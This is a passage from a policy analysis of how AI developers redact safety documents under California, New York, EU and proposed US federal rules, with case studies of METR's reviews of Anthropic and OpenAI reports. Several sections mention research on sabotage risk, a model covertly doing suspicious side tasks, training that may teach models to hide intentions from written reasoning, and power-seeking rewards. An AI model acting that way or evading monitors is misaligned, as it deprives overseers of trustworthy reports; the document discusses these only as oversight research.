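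According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security agency. It also required a yearly audit by an independent firm, with a redacted report for the public. Amendments in March 2026 removed both requirements before they took effect. They also removed the act's own protections for whistleblowers, so an employee who objects to a redaction will have less protection under New York's law than under California's.

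### The European Union

In the EU, the regulator gets much more information than the public does. The AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also prepare technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk, but they do not have to publish their assessments.

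Article 78 of the Act imposes confidentiality duties on the people who receive information, not the companies that supply it. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, as well as public and national security and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings. Authorities must store the information securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their work and have to show that it is, whereas in California a company has to show that a redaction is necessary.

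The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets the rules on publication and is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Developers that sign send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They may redact the model report only where national security laws require it. They publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. The Code does not require them to mark or explain what they leave out.

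In the worked example, the AI Office could expect to read about the monitor's 18 failures by the day the model went on sale. It might have to ask about the engineer's warning, but it would know enough to do so. The public might get a summary with nothing to show that material was missing. This arrangement is better than California's for catching an improper cut, if the AI Office has the staff and the will to read what it receives. It is worse for journalists and independent researchers, who would not know to ask about the missing material.

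The possible penalties are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include failing to supply documents it has requested. Companies that did not sign the Code must also answer these requests.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would add a federal reviewer to the California model. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan, and four other members introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require a developer that redacts a published document to send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Under Secretary could set standards for how companies justify their redactions. All frontier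 developers, not only large ones, would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

In other respects, the July text lets companies withhold more. It drops the word "necessary", so a developer may redact to protect one of the listed interests without having to show that the redaction was needed. It adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the list, which would cover the monitor in the example and might cover its failure rate. A developer could also delay publishing a transparency report if it had released a model only to customers bound to secrecy for security reasons, as long as it gave the Under Secretary the report on time.

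Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor could see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, but the company could require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The text is unclear about whether the Under Secretary could see the full audit report. It requires the company to publish a redacted report and gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to a redacted version, but the general redaction clause seems to entitle the Under Secretary to an unredacted one.

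Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. They could impose only "narrowly tailored" secrecy rules on the organisation, which would have to report any material limit on what it could see. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, assessment reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law.

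The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the kind of statute that the bill's ban on new state obligations targeted. Trahan later revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that neither the revised act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

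Those rival proposals rely more on direct government access. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. An agency that can refuse approval is in a strong position to demand the full text of a safety report. But government access does not guarantee public disclosure, since a licensing agency could hold every test result and publish none of them.

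The table compares the rules for the main documents. The New York rules apply from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act's terms are shown as they stood in July 2026.

| Document | Audience | Grounds for removing information | Duty to justify | Who can review the cuts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frameworks and transparency reports | Public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as those concerns allow | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can investigate and can sue large developers | Five years |
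| California: summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No redaction clause, but only a summary is due | None | Nobody named | No period set |
| New York: frameworks and transparency reports | Public | Same as California | Same as California | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue large developers, and the new office can make rules | Five years |
| EU Code: full model reports | AI Office | National security laws | None stated | AI Office | Ten years for model documentation |
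| EU Code: published summaries | Public | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None stated | AI Office, which has the full reports | Ten years for model documentation |
| FRONTIER Act: published documents | Public | California's grounds plus risk-prevention mechanisms | Yes, and the regulator may set standards | Under Secretary, and auditors of large developers | Five years from publication |

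## How did industry lobbying shape the confidentiality clauses?

In 2025, trade groups asked California's legislators for wider redaction rights and did not get them. They had more success in reducing what companies must publish. The legislature's analyses of SB 53 summarise successive drafts and quote letters from both sides, so readers can compare many of the requests with the changes that followed.

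### The clause that was there from the start

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have made redacted safety records available to the public and the Attorney General, and would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill and turned it into a transparency bill in July 2025. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that the 8 July text already had the redaction clause that is now law, in almost the same words, but omitted the Attorney General's right to request unredacted copies. Wiener may have left it out to win over opponents of the earlier bill,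 but the analysis gives no reason.

Wiener gave a commercial explanation for the clause, saying that developers would publish their protocols in redacted form "to protect intellectual property". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated this in September. Wiener did not mention security in that explanation, although three of the clause's grounds concern it.

### From July to September

The committee's July amendments added a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Auditors would have had access to any material they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. The committee argued that the public should not rely on developers' self-assessments, comparing this to a teacher letting students grade their own exams.

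The same amendments exempted incident reports, employees' reports and audit summaries from public-records requests. Neither of the industry letters quoted in the analysis included a request for this exemption. The amendments also let the Attorney General pass these documents to the legislature and other agencies, so the exemption may have been a precaution that came with this wider sharing.

The 5 September text dropped the audits. It also moved assessments of internal use from companies' websites to confidential submissions, and extended the public-records exemption to cover them. The California State Assembly's analysis attributes the loss of the audits and the move to confidential submission to "opposition concerns". This is direct evidence that lobbying had an effect, but the analysis does not identify the opponents or specify whether they were worried about security, cost or something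 else.

The July text would have made companies disclose any limits they placed on what an outside evaluator could tell the public or officials. It would also have banned contracts that stopped evaluators from reporting catastrophic risks to the Attorney General. By September, the text required companies only to describe the extent of evaluators' involvement, and its whistleblower protections no longer covered outside testers or auditors. A company can therefore publish a compliant report without revealing that its evaluator signed a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

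The table shows the main requests from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which included the trade group TechNet, and from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association.

| Request or objection | Main reason given | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail in published safety protocols | Attackers could use it, and developers need freedom to change methods | Changed as requested |
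| A high-level summary of evaluations instead of a new transparency report | Companies already publish model cards | Changed in part |
| Whistleblower protection that covers contractors without defining them as employees | Risk of misclassifying workers later | Went further: contractors lost the protection |
| Redaction of "other confidential or proprietary information" | No specific harm named | Unchanged |
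| Objection to justifying redactions | Justifications could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| Objection to quarterly summaries for the Office of Emergency Services | Criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain them | Unchanged |

The Assembly's analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made for opponents, so the changes in the first two rows were at least partly a response to opposition. The coalition also thanked legislators for reducing the level of detail. The analysis also lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, although the coalition's July letter had accepted that the bill could cover them.

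The bill's sponsors were in a weak position to demand more disclosure because one of them, Secure AI Project, had told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. That was a good argument for passing the bill, but it made existing practice the standard for what companies should disclose.

### Which requests had a security reason?

The request for less detail rested on a real security argument. The Chamber's coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera plan and guards' procedures online. Such details would help an attacker, but the July text already let a company redact them. Cybersecurity was also only one of the nine topics that the July protocol had to cover, whereas the September text reduced the detail required across the whole document. Companies could then say less about how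 they test for dangerous abilities without having to mark what they left out.

The coalition may have had an innocent reason for asking for more than the redaction clause offered. A company that redacts a passage may have to prove to the Attorney General that the redaction was necessary, so a cautious lawyer would rather not have to publish the passage at all. The coalition also argued, on grounds unrelated to security, that a developer should not be tied to the methods in its published protocol when better ones become available.

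The coalition also named a plausible harm when it objected to the quarterly summaries. A burglar or hacker who got into the state's files might find several companies' assessments together. But the passage it cited from the report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues does not support the objection. In it, they advise caution in disclosing specific vulnerabilities and recommend telling those who can fix them before disclosing them more broadly. They do not warn against giving one state office a confidential summary.

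The coalition's request to redact "other confidential or proprietary information" was purely commercial. The clause already protected trade secrets, so the change would mainly have helped companies withhold information that was not a trade secret, possibly including embarrassing test results they had kept private. This request is the hardest to defend, but it was not a pretext, because the coalition openly asked for commercial protection and did not call it security.

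Chamber of Progress gave both security and commercial reasons. It objected that even describing a redaction could reveal a vulnerability or a business strategy, although the clause requires a description only as far as the underlying concern permits. It also complained that detailed publication raised "legal and reputational risks". The Chamber's coalition also mentioned reputation and trade secrets when it warned that people could abuse the whistleblower protections. SB 53 does not allow redactions to prevent reputational damage, but requiring less disclosure still protects a company's reputation.

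The July letters did not discuss audits because the committee had not yet added them to SB 53. The following month, TechNet (2025) asked legislators to delete the audit requirements from another bill, AB 1018, which concerned automated decision systems. It argued that audits would cost too much, that hardly any firms offered them, and that they could give "competitors, if not foreign adversaries" access to sensitive information. The last argument depends on an auditor leaking information or having ties to a rival. Legislators could reduce that risk with security standards and conflict-of-interest rules. By 2026, several frontier developers had given METR extensive access, which suggests that they could manage the risk when they chose the evaluator and set the terms.

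Lobbying for secrecy is weak evidence of pretext by itself, because a company with a real secret would lobby too. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades and that industries have regularly called disclosure rules an attack on trade secrets. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it cannot show whether a particular claim about AI is false. Lobbying is stronger evidence of pretext when a company asks for an exemption much broader than the harm it describes, or keeps asking after legislators have dealt with that harm.

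### Differences between developers

The September analysis does not name any frontier developer among the bill's opponents. Trade associations argued against the bill, so their letters do not show which company wanted which change. In July, the Chamber's coalition acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and urged legislators not to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the September list of supporters, and it had not been on the July list. In its letter, it wrote approvingly of the confidential summaries of internal use and argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in the law passing, since by its own account it already followed many of the practices the law would require of its rivals.

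Anthropic also influenced an earlier draft. In July, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold it said Anthropic had recently used in its own transparency proposal. That change did not concern confidentiality. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act changed in similar ways. The version that passed the state legislature in June 2025 set maximum penalties ten times as high as the final ones, and the March 2026 amendments removed the audits and state officials' access to unredacted protocols. The timing alone does not show that lobbying caused these changes. They suited the companies, but they also brought New York's law closer to California's, which legislators may have wanted for its own sake.

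The goal of uniform rules would justify removing the officials' access to the protocols. Security justifies it only weakly, because the protocols would help an attacker only if they leaked.

The EU's Code of Practice is closer to what the Chamber's coalition wanted in California, because it has a broad exception for sensitive commercial information and no duty to justify omissions. This does not show that companies obtained the wording by lobbying. The Code could also allow more secrecy towards the public with less harm to oversight, because the AI Office receives the full reports.

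### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Elon Musk's company xAI took the trade-secret argument to court in the last days of 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train it. Unlike SB 53, it has no general clause that lets companies redact trade secrets. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

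xAI made three constitutional arguments, none of which depends on disclosure helping an attacker. It argued that its datasets are property whose value publication would destroy, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) explains that the company described its datasets as carefully selected to give it an advantage and protected by technical controls. xAI also objected under the First Amendment to being forced to speak. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reported its third argument, that the law was unconstitutionally vague, partly because it did not specify how much detail a summary needed.

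xAI's arguments about vagueness and trade secrets are in tension. If the law leaves the level of detail open, a company can try to write a general summary that reveals no secrets. xAI could reply that a company that guesses wrong and writes too little risks a penalty.

In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, and the judge criticized it for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He still let the suit proceed, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In *Trade Secrets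 2026*, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) discuss the ruling as a case where trade-secret law meets AI, in which datasets can qualify as trade secrets but a company has to show that its own do. Courts can receive sensitive evidence under seal, so the need to keep a secret from rivals does not fully excuse describing it vaguely to a judge.

xAI came closer on free speech. In the passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win that argument, but not a likelihood. He noted that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a strong enough reason to compel commercial speech, though California might show that it had others. He also found that the law was probably not too vague.

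The company appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (quoted in Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

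Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries of their training data under the same law, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Their compliance weakens the claim that the law necessarily destroys a developer's trade secrets, though they may have complied by disclosing very little. According to Popular AI, a summary might tell an illustrator which sources a company used and when it collected the data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

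The case could also affect SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws. SB 53 could probably survive a ruling based only on trade secrets, because it lets companies redact them. A broad free-speech ruling would be more dangerous to it, because companies could object to having to publish a report at all, even with their secrets redacted.

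## What have AI developers actually blacked out?

Most of the detailed evidence about redactions in AI safety documents comes from METR, which has read several of these documents in full and publicly described the kind of material the developer removed. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of developers' own risk reports, all about Anthropic. Anthropic therefore appears most often in this evidence partly because it has let an outsider describe its redactions, and a company that hardly appears may be withholding more.

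The table covers four documents whose redactions METR or its staff have described.

| Document | What the developer removed | Main reason given | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, 2025 | Details of data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | Only the details comparing models were material |
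| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Details of a checklist, long extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report | Not given item by item | None |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Five passages | Intellectual property (four) and public safety (one) | Small |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | It could speed up other developers | Large |

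### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage assessed the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded the risk was very low for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It gave METR the full and redacted versions, and asked for public comment on both the redactions and the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the cuts as relatively small. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in place, so readers could see where text was missing. METR judged the cuts by four criteria, including whether they were material, and found them justified on balance. It agreed that the removed details would plausibly help competitors and thought that publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm.

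Some of the missing details were still important. Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would need to reach the same performance. A rival could use that figure to learn how fast Anthropic's methods were improving. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure but recommended that the company summarise what it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate with METR, along with some details of how the two Opus models differed.

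A redaction can therefore be both material and justified. Readers of the pilot report could not check that step of the argument, but they knew which step it was and who had seen the evidence. Even with its access, METR could not directly verify the estimate.

The most important thing METR learned in private came from asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, not from reading redacted text. One assumption was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may learn to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its answers to the checklist remain unpublished, although it later published some information about the problem when it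 released another model.

Only a small team at METR saw the full text at first, though Anthropic later let the rest of METR's core staff discuss the report. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a separate review, which METR also read. METR's non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to the review.

### Opus 4.6 and the February report

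Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with five redactions, each explained in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepted the explanations but found two slightly inaccurate. One passage that Anthropic said it had removed to protect intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. The passage removed for "public safety reasons" also concerned operational security, and METR would have preferred an explanation that mentioned both.

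These are small errors, but only someone with the full text could have found them. The first would also matter legally if California's redaction clause applied to the passage, because the clause covers trade secrets but not everything a company considers commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the five passages with little harm to itself, which makes that passage a mild case of over-redaction.

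METR judged that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions, which were not in the report at all, seem to have mattered more. METR at first had a significant concern about whether the tasks used in training rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic supplied the results of further automated scans and a human review, and METR reduced its concern to a minor one. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the training tasks.

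Another answer concerned a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that the model was significantly better at this than earlier models, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors.

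Readers know about the scan and the flawed test because METR mentioned them in its review. Anthropic's report had no black mark to show that either was left out, so a review limited to the five redactions would have missed both. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them.

The February 2026 risk report shows more clearly that weak evidence can matter more than missing text. METR (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on in the section about automated research and development, but found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model and counted one missing response as negative. Readers who get only a summary of a survey can hardly catch a mistake like that.

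On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR's reading of the full evidence led Anthropic to plan a revision of the section, but an unredacted copy of the original report would have left the public with the same bad argument.

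### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this in similar terms, along with the company's disclosure that its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code it was adding to its products and systems.

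METR also received a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

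The public wording matched the company's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Neither omission has an obvious security justification, because a competitor who learns that the speed-up is about 2, rather than somewhat less than 2, has not learned how to achieve it.

Anthropic might have had a commercial reason, or it might have just shortened a complicated passage. By November it was evidently willing to have the difference published, since it had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review but let METR describe the private wording. That counts against the idea that Anthropic was determined to hide the estimate, and makes it harder to argue that the estimate was too sensitive to publish in August.

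The difference affected how readers understood the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only "not yet" would have had less reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

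Anthropic also redacted one incident in the August report entirely. Readers have only the label to go on, whereas if the company had removed a single sentence, they could have used the rest of the account to judge whether its reason was plausible.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still found a lot of new information in the report's 186 pages, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to publish. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's review supports that assumption for one section of the report, because METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. METR reviewed the section on misaligned behaviour separately in October.

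### The November assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study was METR's own, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

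Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they had been able to share their highest-level conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They added a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items they could not describe:

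- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much Anthropic's methods had improved
- details of bottlenecks that might slow further progress
- details of forecasts.

These redactions were material. The main evidence that remained public was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions, many of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

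A sceptic could accept all those published numbers and still believe that the acceleration was modest. METR's team had seen more than was published, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so the full text might not settle the argument.

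The public did see the results of informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, in which staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it doesn't measure how fast the models improve. Oddly, readers can study these poll results but not the measurements that METR trusted most.

On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Journalists could report METR's judgement and its stated uncertainty, but they could not test either because the evidence was missing.

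### Was the reason good enough?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It did not claim that the information would help someone steal a model or build a weapon. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on social media that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (quoted by Brinsa from the Associated Press). METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

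The reason for withholding is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. From details of bottlenecks, a rival could learn which problems Anthropic had run into, and perhaps which it had solved, and so spend its own money better. But the public also has a strong interest in those details. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Anyone planning for the next few years would want to know how hard METR had looked and what it had found.

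An estimate of algorithmic progress is less useful to a rival, who would learn how much Anthropic's methods had improved but not what they were. Forecasts would be even less useful to a rival's engineers. The forecasts might alarm the rival's managers into spending more, which would also speed up the race, but a public finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled has much the same effect. Some of the redactions may have been more justified than this suggests, because METR found a few of them hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

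Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not using security as a pretext. It allowed METR to publish a more alarming conclusion than the one in the company's own August report. It also let METR show test scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that without those scores the data could be read as a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. A company that wanted to hide the acceleration would have removed them first. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed only what would help a rival or a good deal more.

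One gap in the assessment came from a dropped check rather than a redaction. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The division would interest a competitor, but it would also let the public compare how the company uses its computing power with what it says about safety. If METR had finished the check, Anthropic could have redacted the result, but METR could still have told readers that it existed, and people outside the company could have asked for it.

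METR's independence mattered because so much depended on its judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR therefore had a reason to soften its criticism, which makes its blunt statement about the missing evidence more credible.

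Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. That is reasonable if the alternative was no assessment, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the evidence from everyone else with a claim to see it. Mowshowitz also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### The letters between Anthropic and a UK committee

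British legislators were the first to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. On 27 November, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, received a letter from Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete version by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction. The headline attributes the demand to Parliament, but it came from one committee.

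White replied on 4 December, confirming that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and calling them serious. White gave one explanation for all the redactions, that they removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. For that reason, Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described it as a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

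Byrne wrote back the same day and asked for a copy on a confidential basis by Friday 11 December. White's letter had answered the request of 27 November, before Byrne proposed those terms. White could have offered them without being asked, but did not. Some news summaries combine the two requests, which makes it look as if Anthropic had refused to show MPs the report in confidence.

Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse this proposal, because a parliamentary committee does not develop AI. The company would have to argue that the committee might leak the confidential copy, that MPs do not need it, or that sharing it with one legislature would oblige the company to share it with others. White's letter contains none of these arguments. A leak is a reasonable worry, but Anthropic could reduce the risk by showing the text to a few people without letting them keep it.

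The committee also did not get the explanation it had reportedly requested for each redaction. Anthropic could have listed the redactions, separating the bottlenecks from the forecasts and giving a reason for each. METR had already published descriptions of the important redactions, so Anthropic could have started from those without revealing anything new.

Byrne wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. That is a fair reading of "commercially sensitive", but it leaves out the other half of White's reasoning, the danger of speeding up other developers.

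That danger is also a good reason to inform legislators. White's letter mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for laws that include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. To write such a limit, legislators would have to decide what to measure and what value to set. Some of the redacted evidence consists of attempts to measure that speed. Anthropic is therefore asking governments to regulate self-improvement while withholding evidence of how fast it is happening from at least one group of legislators.

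### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's best-documented redactions are in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. In an online discussion of the evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing: details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances METR had asked OpenAI to give, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato stressed that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a document that METR had not intended as a robust formal check on the company.

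OpenAI had a plausible commercial reason to limit the extracts, because a competitor could use long samples of a model's reasoning to train an imitation. But researchers read such samples for signs that a model is being deceptive or knows it is being tested. With shorter extracts, readers see examples that METR chose and have to trust that the longer ones would not have looked different.

For Google and Meta, the nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the four companies had been important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's report, but it doesn't show how much Google or Meta would black out of a detailed risk report of their own.

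xAI did not take part in that study, and METR lists no review of an xAI risk report. It did include xAI in a February 2025 list of companies that had published safety policies. Without an outsider who has compared a full document with the published one, nobody can say whether xAI redacts a lot or a little. Its lawsuit over California's training-data law shows that it will fight to keep some information secret, but that is information about its data and not about safety tests.

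A document with no redactions may still omit a great deal, as Google's answers to the 2025 Transparency Index show. Counting redactions is especially uninformative for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under SB 53, because a company can keep its framework so general that it contains nothing the company would want to redact.

A report with no redactions can also be a sign of good drafting. A company that knows it will publish a report may put the sensitive details in a separate file from the beginning, so nothing needs to be blacked out. To tell careful drafting from evasion, a reader can check whether the report gives results as well as procedures. A company that reports how often its monitor failed but redacts how the monitor works has disclosed more than one that redacts nothing and says only that it tests its monitor regularly.

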